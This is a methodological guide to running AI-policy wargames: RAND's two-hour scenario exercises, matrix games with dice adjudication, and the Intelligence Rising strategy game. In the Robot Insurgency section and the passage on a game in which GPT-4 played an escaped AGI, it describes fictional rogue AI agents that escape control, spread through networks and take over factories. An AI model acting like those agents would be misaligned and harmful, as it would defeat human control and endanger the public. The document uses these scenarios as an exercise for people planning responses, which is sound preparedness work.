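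In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson 1996) reprints the whole exercise booklet, which is still a helpful model for anyone writing their own. The exercise took about four hours. Groups of eight to ten players, each under a chairman, revised a draft memo to the president and tried to agree on recommendations. Two or more groups usually played at once and compared their answers after each step. More than 170 people took part, including four-star officers and senior executives from information-systems companies.

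The organisers compared the teams' answers, which kept them from mistaking one team's view for a consensus. On 3 June 1995, seven teams worked through the same booklet and discussed who in government should lead the defence against cyberattacks. One team proposed a national information officer reporting to the vice president, another wanted someone in the White House budget office, and a third warned that strong government action might be counterproductive.

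Girven calls the AGI version a "modified" Day After. It takes half as long as the cyber exercise, has two turns instead of three steps, and makes the return to the day before optional. Dropping the memo also saves time, but the memo made players commit to a text and left a record in their own words. Organisers can recover some of these benefits by having the group agree on one or two sentences for the president at the end of each turn and reading them aloud.

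### The procedure

The format takes 10 to 16 players, and RAND scheduled a session only when it was confident of getting 10 people from varied professions. To find officials for its rogue-agent scenario, it started with offices that dealt substantially with AI policy, added agencies whose security work AGI might affect, and then followed up on recommendations. Smith and colleagues wanted some policymakers with technical knowledge of AI and some without, because a real crisis would probably involve both.

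Each participant plays a member of the Principals Committee. The role-play is light: participants represent the interests and responsibilities of a post but need not stick to them or imitate anyone who has held it. A former diplomat can play the Treasury Secretary and worry about bank runs without knowing how the department approves its documents. Participants in some other groups in the series have no roles and speak from their own experience.

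The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has convened the meeting. This gives the facilitator a reason within the story to keep time, ask a quiet department for its view and insist on a recommendation. It also makes it tempting to steer the discussion, since a real adviser would have opinions. The facilitator can usually move the discussion along without revealing an opinion by asking what the president needs to hear.

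A subject expert opens turn 1 by briefing the players on the crisis from intelligence reports and public information, and the players can ask clarifying questions. They have not prepared, so nearly everything they know about the situation comes from this briefing. If the expert sounds more certain in one session than in the next, the scenario has in effect changed, so it is safer for the expert to read from a fixed text and keep a written list of answers. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the group's objectives, its options and their likely effects. The options include those that the players' imaginary staffs have drawn up.

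In turn 2 the expert returns with news that usually worsens the crisis but sometimes only takes it in an unexpected direction. The group discusses objectives and options again, and the facilitator then asks the players to judge their first response. Asking "Were we wrong?" invites hindsight, because the players now know facts they lacked earlier. It is more useful to ask which of their first decisions would have been hard to reverse.

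Some sessions end with a backcast, which is the old "day before" step moved to the last few minutes.

### A possible timetable

RAND gives the order of events but doesn't say how to divide the 120 minutes among them. The timetable below, for a group of 12, is this report's own.

| Minutes | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Aim, roles and rules, including whether the notes will name anyone | Facilitator |
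| 7–17 | First briefing and clarifying questions | Expert |
| 17–20 | Each player writes down one objective and one action | Players, in silence |
| 20–45 | Turn 1 discussion: objectives first, then options | Facilitator |
| 45–50 | Recommendation to the president, read back aloud | Facilitator |
| 50–60 | Second briefing and clarifying questions | Expert |
| 60–63 | Each player writes down one objective and one action | Players, in silence |
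| 63–90 | Turn 2 discussion | Facilitator |
| 90–95 | Recommendation to the president, read back aloud | Facilitator |
| 95–103 | Look back at the first recommendation | Facilitator |
| 103–115 | Backcast, or a longer turn 2 | Facilitator |
| 115–120 | Organisers explain which facts they invented and collect the written answers | Facilitator |

The two discussions total 52 minutes. Even if the facilitator never spoke, each of the 12 players would have just over four minutes to speak in total, and with 16 players each would have three and a quarter. A group that starts ten minutes late should therefore drop the backcast rather than shorten the discussions.

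### The notes

A dedicated notetaker records the discussion under three headings: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues cover the judgements players try to make and the uncertainties they need to resolve first. The notes include points that players only imply. Suppose the player in charge of Homeland Security says, "I'm not grounding every drone in the country because three of them crashed." The issue is whether anyone can tell the dangerous drones from the safe ones. The implied capability is grounding a single drone model, and the implied playbook would list which manufacturers and operators to call.

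This is efficient, but it lets the notetaker's own ideas into the record. Someone else reading the drone remark might decide that the player simply opposed drastic measures. Marking each entry as "said" or "inferred" and adding the time and the speaker's role helps others check the notetaker's interpretation.

After several runs, the RAND analysts who watched compare notes and pick out the issues on which players' decisions depended. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a point came up in, but seldom how many players agreed with it. A point that one person mentioned in each of four runs could therefore appear as a finding from "all exercises". Organisers can avoid this by counting supporters and noting objections during each run.

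### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's rogue-agent scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Its options include taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

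Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Smith and colleagues chose this sequence to serve two lines of research. Turn 1 is useful for studying any large attack that uses AI, including one by a state, while turn 2 deals with loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and cannot readily be stopped. The four runs began in spring 2025 and had a total of 50 players.

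| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, so the findings describe how a mixed group of Washington specialists discussed the crisis.

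### What the players wanted

Every group tried to work out who had launched the attack, because the answer changed what players wanted to do about China.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond forcefully, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
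| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

Players considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue agent. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in ways to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, every group also wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up before the crisis.

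Players were bound to discuss attribution because the writers withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the matters to decide, so the demand for it is not very surprising. The problem also arises outside AI. Thirty years earlier, Molander and colleagues had concluded from their cyber exercises that the United States might not know who was attacking it, or even that an attack was under way. The conflict in the table is more informative because it shows that if a committee wrongly blames China on the first night, it may lose the partner it needs a week later.

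Some players looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label is slightly too strong, because isolating a data centre could cut off hospitals or banks that depend on it, and the players admitted when discussing emergency measures that they didn't know what the side effects would be. But none of these steps requires the committee to identify the attackers, so they are a sensible first recommendation while investigators work.

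Fear of another attack made players more willing to take risks, and the less they knew about what might come next, the more they favoured aggressive or disruptive measures. All four groups asked whether the government could shut down particular systems instead of everything at once, and whether it had the means to do even that. Because companies own most of these systems and some of the robots come from abroad, players thought any shutdown would need manufacturers' help. Two groups that discussed shutdown switches in a backcast also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

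In turn 2, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Supporters compared this to civil defence, while opponents feared that people would smash equipment needed for recovery.

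Players in only one run raised one of the most important points, that agents this widespread had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network. If so, most of the coordination with companies, allies and China that all four groups recommended would have to pass through channels the agents might control. RAND included secure communications in its list of capabilities, but organisers who kept only the points common to every run would have missed this one.

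### What two hours buys

The short format has let RAND play its scenarios often and with many people. Girven reports more than 1,400 player hours over RAND's first 52 runs, or about 13 players per two-hour run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) later covered ten runs of a single scenario with 119 players.

Organisers can also repeat an exercise with one element changed to see how the results differ. RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can attribute the attack quickly, and to give other groups a finished playbook to criticise. These runs should be more informative than the original wish list of seven capabilities and five playbooks, because the first players didn't have to choose among them. Even without a rerun, a facilitator could use the last few minutes to have each player divide ten points among the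 group's proposals.

A drawback of the short format is that the script is fixed, so players do not face the consequences of their decisions. Suppose a group blames China in turn 1 and recommends sending ships towards Taiwan. In turn 2 it learns that AI agents were responsible, but not whether China responded with ships of its own or would still take a call from Washington. The group can regret its mistake and then ask for Chinese cooperation as if nothing had happened. The exercise therefore does not test whether waiting would have been wiser.

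The facilitator can partly remedy this by asking a China specialist, after the second briefing, to spend two minutes describing how Beijing would probably have reacted to the group's first recommendation. Every group still gets the same scripted news, so the notes remain broadly comparable, and players at least hear that their decision had a downside. The reaction is still only one expert's opinion and can't replace a real opponent.

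A compressed script can also make a threat seem larger than it is. Molander and colleagues noticed that players in the cyber exercises usually became more worried during the session. They also admit that they deliberately packed severe versions of the possible threats into a short period. The players were responding partly to this concentration, though they may also have been learning about a real danger. The closing explanation should therefore mention that the scriptwriters did not estimate how probable the agents' takeover was.

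### When the discussion goes wrong

A senior player, such as a former deputy secretary, can settle the discussion unintentionally by speaking first, because everyone else then adds detail to the same proposal. The facilitator should suspect this when no one has disagreed for ten minutes, or when players look at one person before answering. The silent writing in the timetable is meant for this situation. If five people wrote down "contact Beijing" and nobody has mentioned it aloud, the facilitator can say that the president has seen a paper proposing it and ask a junior player to make the case. Calling on departments in a fixed order, with the most senior person last, also works. It's courteous to arrange this with that person beforehand, and most experienced officials will understand why.

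The prepared options can have a similar effect. They save time, but a group that receives three courses of action tends to debate those three. In the 1995 cyber exercise, for example, the organisers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the core of networks and procedures that would keep the country functioning under attack. Most players found it attractive, though Team B at the June session thought it neither feasible nor affordable. Molander and colleagues quote one remark as representative of the final consensus: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." The idea may have been sound, but its popularity is weak evidence of that because the organisers had supplied it.

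Players have probably anchored on the listed options if they refer to them by number, or edit the wording of one before anybody has said what it should achieve. The facilitator can take the options away for five minutes and ask what the president should want to be true in a week. The facilitator can also ask what the staff left out. In a research exercise, it is better still to hold the options back until players have proposed their own, and to have the notetaker record which ideas came before the list and which came after. The discussion will be slower and less tidy, and groups with little knowledge of AI may need the list sooner.

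Requests for more information are harder to handle because RAND wants to know which facts players look for, so a question about who launched the attack belongs in the notes under key issues. Such requests become a problem when the group uses them to postpone a decision. Typical signs are a third request for the same fact or a recommendation only to convene a task force.

A player acting as Treasury Secretary might refuse to discuss closing the stock exchange until somebody confirms that China was behind the attack. The facilitator can then say that confirmation won't arrive before the meeting ends, and ask what the player would recommend if China was responsible and if it wasn't. If the player would close the exchange either way, the group can take that step now. If the recommendation depends on the answer, the notetaker can add that specific question to the list of issues, and the facilitator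 can ask what the exchange should do in the hours before anyone knows.

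## Running a matrix game

Unlike RAND's two-hour script, a matrix game includes an opponent who reacts, which makes it harder to compare groups. The game needs a map or whiteboard, a page of briefing for each role, two dice and an umpire who can keep the game moving.

### Origin and military use

Chris Engle experimented for several years before producing his 1992 booklets. According to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, he was a clinical social worker at Indiana University who wanted a wargame made of words. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016), a memoir by the British wargamer Bob Cordery, dates Engle's first article on the idea to May 1988. By that July, Engle was having two players give opposing accounts of how an event turned out and argue over which was better. A referee decided if they couldn't agree quickly.

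Early players had a pack of 54 cue cards for building arguments. In 1991 Cordery and a colleague ran a game about the Peninsular War twice and found that players no longer needed the cards after a couple of turns. Each argument still consisted of an action, a result and three reasons. One early player's opening argument, "I win!", failed because the player could not support it with three reasons.

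Engle's own free rules, which *History of Wargaming Project* prints, are looser. Someone starts with a problem and says what happens next, there is no order of play, and anyone can alter the story. Major Tom Mouat runs the wargaming school at the Defence Academy of the UK, and his *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020) sets out a stricter military form, with a fixed order of play, one action per player each turn and a formal chance to object. The Academy has used a matrix game on a cyber course, and Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, plays them frequently, according to its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023).

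### Roles, briefs and secret aims

Mouat recommends six to eight roles, while ShadowBox Training thinks a subject with four to six distinct sets of interests is enough. The choice of roles determines the balance of the game, because each role gets one action per turn. Mouat warns against simply listing the countries in a region. In a Baltic game with eight states, Russia would have one action against seven. He would merge the Baltic states into one role and perhaps the Nordic states into another, and add a role for Russian dissidents.

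Games on military AI can have the same problem. If a ministry has its navy, its air force, two suppliers and three allies each play themselves, the rival again faces seven opponents. The ministry could instead be one role, played by a team whose members have conflicting briefs. For example, the navy might want a system now while a legal office wants more tests. Mouat uses such teams for coalition governments and lets them act only when they agree. Merging roles has a drawback, though, because matrix games usually treat all actors as equals. Dstl complains that this overstates the importance of some actors and understates that of others.

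A brief should fit on one side of paper and describe the world as the role sees it. Mouat bases his briefs on the role's own public statements. His North Korean brief, for example, comes from North Korean websites. An AI company's brief could draw on its safety policy and its letters to investors. For analytical games, he has players write their own objectives after reading the brief, which also shows whether they have read it. At least one objective should reach four or five years ahead, so that players have a reason to look beyond short-term moves.

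Secret aims give players a reason to examine agreements that seem to suit everyone. An AI developer's brief might say that its latest update made the system less accurate in fog and that the company wants to fix this before anyone finds out. The role should plausibly be able to hide the aim, and the aim should matter to the decision the organisers want to study.

A player can also take a secret action by writing it down and handing it to the umpire, who reveals it when the relevant event occurs. Mouat allows this only for misdirection. His example is the email server full of fake documents that Emmanuel Macron's campaign left for hackers in 2017. In an AI game, a rival might plant false entries in a shipping register that the ministry's software relies on. The note has to name the register and the event that triggers the deception, or the player may later claim that it covered whatever the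 ministry did.

### The steps of a turn

Each role goes through the same five steps:

1. The player states one action and a measurable effect. "We improve our cyber defences" is too vague, while "we halve the time it takes to remove an intruder from the logistics network" gives the umpire something to judge.
2. The player gives reasons why it would work.
3. The other players give reasons why it might not.
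4. The umpire weighs both sets of reasons or asks the group to do so. If doubt remains, the player rolls dice.
5. The umpire writes the result where everyone can see it. Later arguments may use it as an established fact.

Players often want to do several things at once. Mouat limits them to one action because choosing a priority produces part of the insight, and he assumes the role's other activities continue as usual. Players may make arguments about each other's forces, such as that an opponent's soldiers have low morale because nobody has paid them, but they may not argue that another player changes their mind, since that person is in the room and can answer.

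An objection may concern either the chance of success or what happens afterwards, and the umpire has to separate the two. "Your drones can't fly in this wind" lowers the odds. "Your drones will frighten the neighbours" assumes that they fly, so it belongs in the description of the result. In AI games many objections are of the second sort, and an umpire who subtracts for them makes the technology seem less capable when the real worry is what it would do if it worked.

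Mouat recommends at least six turns, so that players face the consequences of their early decisions, and no more than 30 minutes per turn. With six roles, that leaves five minutes per action. Groups new to the format need a rehearsal, and Mouat has the players in two opposing roles each make an example argument before play begins.

### The arithmetic of two dice

Under one common rule, the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of 7 or more. Each strong reason adds 1 to the roll and each strong objection subtracts 1. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, which gives these chances:

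| Net modifier | Dice must show | Ways out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 91.7% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83.3% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72.2% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58.3% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 41.7% |
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 27.8% |

The first good reason adds 13.9 percentage points to an action's chance of success, the second 11.1 and the third 8.3, so a long list of reasons helps less than players expect. An action with no modifiers succeeds more often than it fails. Mouat calls this a narrative bias and accepts it because it moves the story along. Organisers who want even odds can roll one red die and one green, and count a 7 as a failure when the red die is higher. This reduces the winning combinations from 21 to 18 out of 36.

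Officials learn most from the rule when a plan has several steps. Suppose a ministry wants to bring an AI targeting aid into service. It must obtain data from abroad, retrain the model, pass a field trial and win a vote in parliament. If each step has a modifier of +1, and so a 72.2% chance of success, all four succeed only about 27% of the time (0.722⁴ ≈ 0.272). The figure is 48% with +2 per step and 12% without modifiers. Officials who approve such a plan one step at a time may never notice that it will probably fail.

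If the ministry can repeat a failed step and the game lasts six turns, its chance of completing all four steps rises to about 78%. With a fixed delivery date, the ministry loses that protection. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps seldom are. If the foreign data are bad, the retraining and the trial will probably both fail.

Some officials refuse to roll dice, which they associate with children's games. Mouat tells them they can avoid rolling by proposing an action that everyone agrees cannot fail. He also hands the dice to the player responsible for the action and asks whether the risk is acceptable. A player who says no can spend the turn preparing and try later with better odds, but the opponent gets a free move. This roughly resembles the choice between fielding a system now and testing it for another year.

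### Umpire, vote or estimated probability

An umpire who sets the modifiers alone works quickly and can correct a group that knows little about the subject. However, players may attribute the outcome to the umpire instead of their own decisions, and Mouat thinks the game loses much of its value when that happens. Rulings also vary, as they did in free Kriegsspiel, and Dstl warns that an umpire may treat two similar actions differently even within one game.

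Voting shares the judgement among the players. In the student game described in Victoria University of Wellington's *Strategic Studies*, the other players vote on whether a move is plausible, and a majority is enough to approve it. This is simple, but it removes the risk that a plausible move will fail. If everyone thinks each of four steps has a 60% chance of success, all four would pass a plausibility vote, but the whole plan would succeed only 13% of the time if dice decided each step. Mouat prefers to let voters also answer "I'm not sure". A narrow majority suggests a weak effect that few people care about if many voters are unsure, but a divisive one if hardly any are, and opponents can exploit the backlash to a divisive effect later.

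In the estimated probabilities method, everyone present chooses, without discussion, a card showing how likely they think the action is to succeed, and all reveal their cards together. The umpire takes the most common or the middle value, and the player rolls dice against it. Mouat recommends this method for policy and analytical games because forecasting research suggests that a diverse group whose members judge independently does better than individuals. The method also records what each person believed. Mouat has to ask competitive players to step out of their roles when they estimate, and some can't. Dstl is more sceptical and warns that pooling the players' views can reinforce group-think.

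Dstl's warning matters more in games on advanced AI than in games about a border dispute. Pooled estimates work when people hold different pieces of relevant knowledge. Suppose six officials give an AI agent a 70% chance of mapping an enemy network undetected, and the only engineer in the room gives it 10%. The middle value and the most common value are both 70%, so the engineer's estimate doesn't affect the result. Mouat suggests discussing extreme estimates quickly. On a technical question, the umpire should ask whoever gave the extreme estimate to explain it, then let everyone choose a card again.

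| Method | Best use | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire sets the modifiers | Teaching, or players new to the subject | The reason for each modifier |
| Vote | Large or multinational groups, and players who reject dice | Votes for, against and unsure |
| Estimated probability | Research into what officials believe | Every card, with the role and profession of the person who played it |

### A worked turn

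The following example turn is invented, including its countries, system, figures and dice rolls. One role is a defence ministry that patrols an undersea cable with uncrewed boats. The boats' software spots ships that slow down over the cable and alerts an officer, who decides whether a boat should block them. The other roles are the company that developed the software, a rival state with research ships in the area, and an ally whose waters contain half the cable's route. Each turn represents two weeks, and the umpire sets the dice modifiers.

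The ministry goes first. Its boats will block suspicious ships without waiting for an officer, cutting the response time from 25 minutes to five. It argues that the boats spotted 19 of 20 such ships in a trial (+1) and are already on patrol, so only a software setting has to change (+1). The ally objects that it has not agreed to this in its own waters (−1). The rival points out that fishing boats slow down there every day. The umpire gives no modifier for that, because it concerns what the boats will do once they have permission. The ministry needs a 6, rolls a 4 and a 2, and just succeeds. Because the result is narrow, the umpire rules that the response time falls to five minutes but that one boat has blocked an allied trawler for three hours.

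Next, the rival wants the ally to suspend the patrols. The umpire refuses because that decision belongs to the ally's player. The rival instead proposes to publish film of the trawler to reduce support for the patrols in the ally's coastal towns. The trawler incident is now an established fact (+1), and a research ship was close enough to film it (+1). The ministry replies that people in those towns distrust the rival's state media (−1). The rival needs 6 or higher and rolls an 8.

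The developer promises an update that will halve the false alarms within two weeks. The developer has 400 hours of recordings of fishing traffic (+1). An engineer on the ministry's team says that the old software labelled those recordings, so the new version would learn its mistakes (−1). The ally adds that two weeks leaves no time for trials at sea (−1). The developer needs an 8 and rolls a 7. The umpire uses the engineer's objection to explain the failure, so players now know that the next attempt will need people to label the recordings.

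Finally, the ally wants to place an officer in the patrol centre who can recall any boat in the ally's waters. The umpire asks the ministry, which agrees because the ally's port services the boats, so no dice roll is needed.

| Role | Net modifier | Needed | Roll | Fact for later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | +1 | 6 | 6 | Boats block ships without an officer's approval; one has blocked a trawler |
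| Rival state | +1 | 6 | 8 | Support for the patrols has fallen in the ally's coastal towns |
| AI developer | −1 | 8 | 7 | The update failed; false alarms continue |
| Ally | None | No roll | None | An allied officer can recall boats in the ally's waters |

At the end of each turn, the umpire reads out the facts and asks what else follows from them. For example, a player might notice that a boat chasing a ship across the sea boundary passes to a different commander mid-chase. The umpire adds this issue to the board, where it stays until a player uses an action to address it.

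The turn also shows how much can depend on one ruling. If the umpire had subtracted 1 for the fishing boats, the ministry would have needed a 7 and failed, and there would have been no trawler and no film. Dstl complains that poor notes of such judgements leave analysts unable to work out how sensitive an outcome was to them. Writing the reason beside each modifier takes a few seconds and lets analysts find rulings like this one.

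### Negotiation and the closing discussion

Players negotiate between turns, in a corner of the room if they want secrecy. A short time limit keeps the game moving. Mouat asks organisers of analytical games to record what each side offered, whether they agreed, and their public and private reasons. After the turn above, the developer might offer to pay for sea trials if the ally keeps the results confidential. A procurement office could find the record of that negotiation more useful than the result of any dice roll.

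When play ends, Mouat has each player read out their objectives and explain why they succeeded or failed. Players learn each other's hidden aims and why a partner behaved oddly earlier in the game. He then asks the group who won. If everybody names the same role, he would look more closely at what it did. In a game about military AI, it is also worth asking whether that role won through its arguments, its luck or its technology, which can often be worked out from the record of modifiers.

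The closing question can also be about how useful one source of information or advice was. A lecturer interviewed in UK Strategic Command's *From hobby to classroom* (2025) puts intelligence students through a crisis in a matrix-style game, then has them assess how useful intelligence was to them. A facilitator can do the same for an AI adviser by asking players which decisions would have been different without it.

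### Matrix games about AI

*REAIM War Game*, which de Nooijer and Stolk wrote for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, has the fullest published rules for a matrix-style game on military AI. They meant the game for students at a summit on responsible military AI. Two invented states, two companies, aid organisations, insurgents, a drug cartel and cyber criminals compete in a megacity, an Arctic region and cyberspace. Each has a hidden objective. The game has three turns, each covering 6 to 12 months, and jumps ahead several years after each turn to bring in more advanced AI.

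Players attach AI capabilities to their units face down and must reveal a capability to everyone before using it in an argument. This makes players weigh the advantage against the secrecy they lose, as real armed forces would. Developing a new capability costs money and succeeds 40% to 80% of the time, so no faction can count on its research succeeding.

After hearing the arguments, the facilitator sets the chance of success in steps of 10%, and the player rolls a ten-sided die. The further a failed roll is from the target, the worse the side effects. This rule alone would make actions that are likely to succeed almost free of danger, but software can work well for months and then fail badly. So under a second rule, a player who rolls the worst number rolls again, and on five of the ten results something worse happens, such as a fatal error by the AI. The chance of this is one in 20, even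 when an action has a 90% chance of success. Organisers using two six-sided dice can get a similar effect by treating a double one as an accident, which happens once in 36 rolls.

In *QuAI Sera Sera* (2024), a matrix game about AGI, Griffin and Riggs had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, secretly play an escaped AGI against six people. Secrecy is useful because people who know they face a machine may respond to its reputation instead of its moves. Matrix games suit this kind of experiment because players need only words to take part. Two companies have since built language models to play roles in matrix wargames, according to Halldale's *AI role player game unveiled at DSET*.

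A single game can show that a model can fill the role, and it can produce moves that the organisers had not considered. It provides very little evidence of how an escaped AGI would behave, because GPT-4 was not an AGI and had learned from a large body of human writing that includes many stories about escaped machines. With one group of six, nobody can tell whether the result came from the model's skill, the umpire's generosity or luck. Several games with the model and several with a hidden human in the same role would be a better test.

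### What goes wrong, and the remedies

Dstl observes that matrix games reward people for arguing confidently in front of a group, so persuasive speakers win more than they should. The one-page *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) adds that players who are less comfortable in the language may be at a disadvantage in multinational games. One remedy is Mouat's rule that each side speaks once and then stays silent. If rank is the problem, senior people can vote last or everyone can reveal a card at once, as in the two-hour exercise. In a 1994 game about the Spanish Civil War, Cordery had players hand in written arguments and ruled on them in the order they arrived. This removes the advantage of speaking well, though it rewards people who write fast.

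A missing expert is harder to notice, because the game runs smoothly without one. Dstl finds that play drifts towards the subjects the players know. Diplomats will probably propose summits and sanctions, and not ask whether the AI can run without its data centre. Mouat would have an expert panel answer technical questions and explain its reasoning, and leave political questions to the players. He cites research in which role-play predicted people's decisions in conflicts better than experts did. That research covers only human decisions, so it doesn't support letting players decide what a new AI model can do.

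The umpire should keep dice for real uncertainty, such as whether the enemy will find a drone in time. Games sometimes use dice to settle a fact that somebody could look up, such as whether the drone's software works without a satellite link. The roll gives the group a 58.3% chance of believing that the software works, and every later argument may rest on the result. For such facts, the umpire should check the organisers' capability sheet first and then ask an expert. If neither has the answer, the umpire can announce an assumption and note that someone must check it after the game.

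Unfamiliar technology also tends to get overly generous odds of success. Under Mouat's rule, an action succeeds automatically if nobody objects, which is sensible when the players know the subject. In a game about AI, players may stay silent only because they don't know enough to object. A player who claims that an AI agent will rewrite an enemy's air-defence software overnight could then face fewer objections than one who wants to move a tank battalion, because everyone at the table can think of ways that moving tanks might fail.

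Mouat's distinction between reasonable assumptions and established facts is a partial remedy. Players may assume that trained police can handle an unarmed crowd, but if they want the crowd to win, they must first argue that it has weapons or numbers. Similarly, the umpire can refuse to count an AI ability as a reason until it appears on the capability sheet or a player has won an argument for it. A very ambitious feat can require up to three successful actions, which is Mouat's limit for large projects and heavily protected targets. If each action has a 72.2% chance of success, all three succeed 38% of the time.

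A game could also bring back the old cue cards, this time to supply objections. *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming*, a set of slides from the UK Defence Academy, lists weaknesses that could go on the cards: nobody can see why the system chose a target, someone has poisoned its training data, or its information is out of date. The slides illustrate the last weakness with 10 April 1998, the date of Northern Ireland's peace agreement. After that date, a system trained on older data might still have classed the politician Gerry Adams as a terrorist. One player could hold the cards and object to every claim about AI, though the umpire would still have to judge whether each objection applied.

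When a player calls an outcome "definite" or "impossible", Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* suggests asking for a percentage. People who say that an AI system will definitely work often say 80% when asked for a number, and the group can then discuss what happens in the 20% of cases where it fails.

Dstl's own, more drastic remedy is its game CONTESTED, which gives players a long list of possible actions and a booklet with each action's chance of success and likely effects. Specialists reviewed the entries and players tested them, and anyone who disagrees with a number can change it before play. Setting the odds in advance makes games easier to compare and lets officials run one without an experienced umpire. For advanced AI, the numbers would still be guesses, but players could inspect them. A list also discourages players from making moves its writers didn't imagine, and those moves are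 a main reason to play a matrix game. A ministry with time for both could start with two or three matrix games, collect the actions and objections that players invent, and have specialists set odds for them before it runs the stricter game.

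## Running a longer strategy game

A longer strategy game needs more rules fixed before play than a matrix game does, because it must keep track of choices players made several turns earlier. Teams run states and AI companies over several simulated years. A government that ignores a laboratory's security in the first turn may see a rival steal the laboratory's model in the fourth, and a company that hires most of the good researchers early will do faster research for the rest of the game. RAND's two-hour, fixed-script exercises cannot show these delayed effects.

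Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game of this kind. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about the gradual development of AI, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### From free role-play to written rules

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game began in July 2017 as unstructured role-play and then changed. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, the designers divided players into four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. They gave the teams a limited number of actions, a set of resources and a chart of technologies to research. They had tried other teams in the earlier free-form games, but those that could neither do advanced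 AI research nor regulate it had few moves and seldom affected the outcome.

The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. The online version added conditions for winning and losing, a simpler technology chart and "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. When in-person play resumed in 2022, facilitators noticed that players paid more attention and took more inventive actions than they had online. They also found the story easier to follow in person than across several video calls and a stream of private messages.

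A session takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and that "it just doesn't work". The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allow about 30 minutes for each of four to six rounds. Each round represents two years, so a full game covers 8 to 12 years. Cutting rounds may not work because a two-round game would barely reach the first US presidential election.

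### The turn and its parts

Each turn has four steps:

1. Teams take in the state of the world and negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. It does not know what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator resolves everything at once, rolling dice where an action might fail.
4. The facilitator narrates the consequences and updates each team's resources.

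Roles in a matrix game act one after another, but in the longer strategy game they choose at the same time, so nobody can respond until the next turn, two simulated years later. A state may announce a treaty in the same turn that its partner starts a secret project to break it.

Teams usually have two or three players, enough for them to argue among themselves. The choice of teams determines which conflicts can arise in the game. *No Man's Land*, from the American investment firm Lux Capital, describes a game in which eight players lead AI companies, political offices and defence organisations, and have to weigh safety research against better capabilities. The game suits a procurement office, but all eight roles are American, so no player can respond as China. In The Endgame, a much larger game, groups of three played OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" and "The Public". *Thoughts on AI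 Safety Megagame Design* criticises this setup for treating very different actors as if they all took the same kinds of action.

The resources in Intelligence Rising are soft power (influence over laws, events and opinion), hard power (military), cyber power, a budget and AI talent. The limit of two policy actions per turn also makes attention scarce. A government team that uses both actions on an election has none left for AI that turn.

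The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to make outcomes uncertain, and each 5 or 6 is a success. If each point of cyber power used in an attack adds one die, and the attack needs only one success, then one point gives a 33% chance, two give 56%, four give 80% and seven give 94%. A team with many points can make a single attack almost certain to succeed, but it could often do more damage by dividing the same points between two attacks.

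The technology chart has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. A first-level language model gives its developer an extra point of talent and unlocks a text-completion product that raises the budget and a propaganda tool that raises soft power. Early leaders therefore tend to pull further ahead. At the fourth level, players can develop AGI or "comprehensive AI services". In this game, AGI means a system that pursues goals of its own, while comprehensive AI services are a collection of narrower systems that could transform society just as much.

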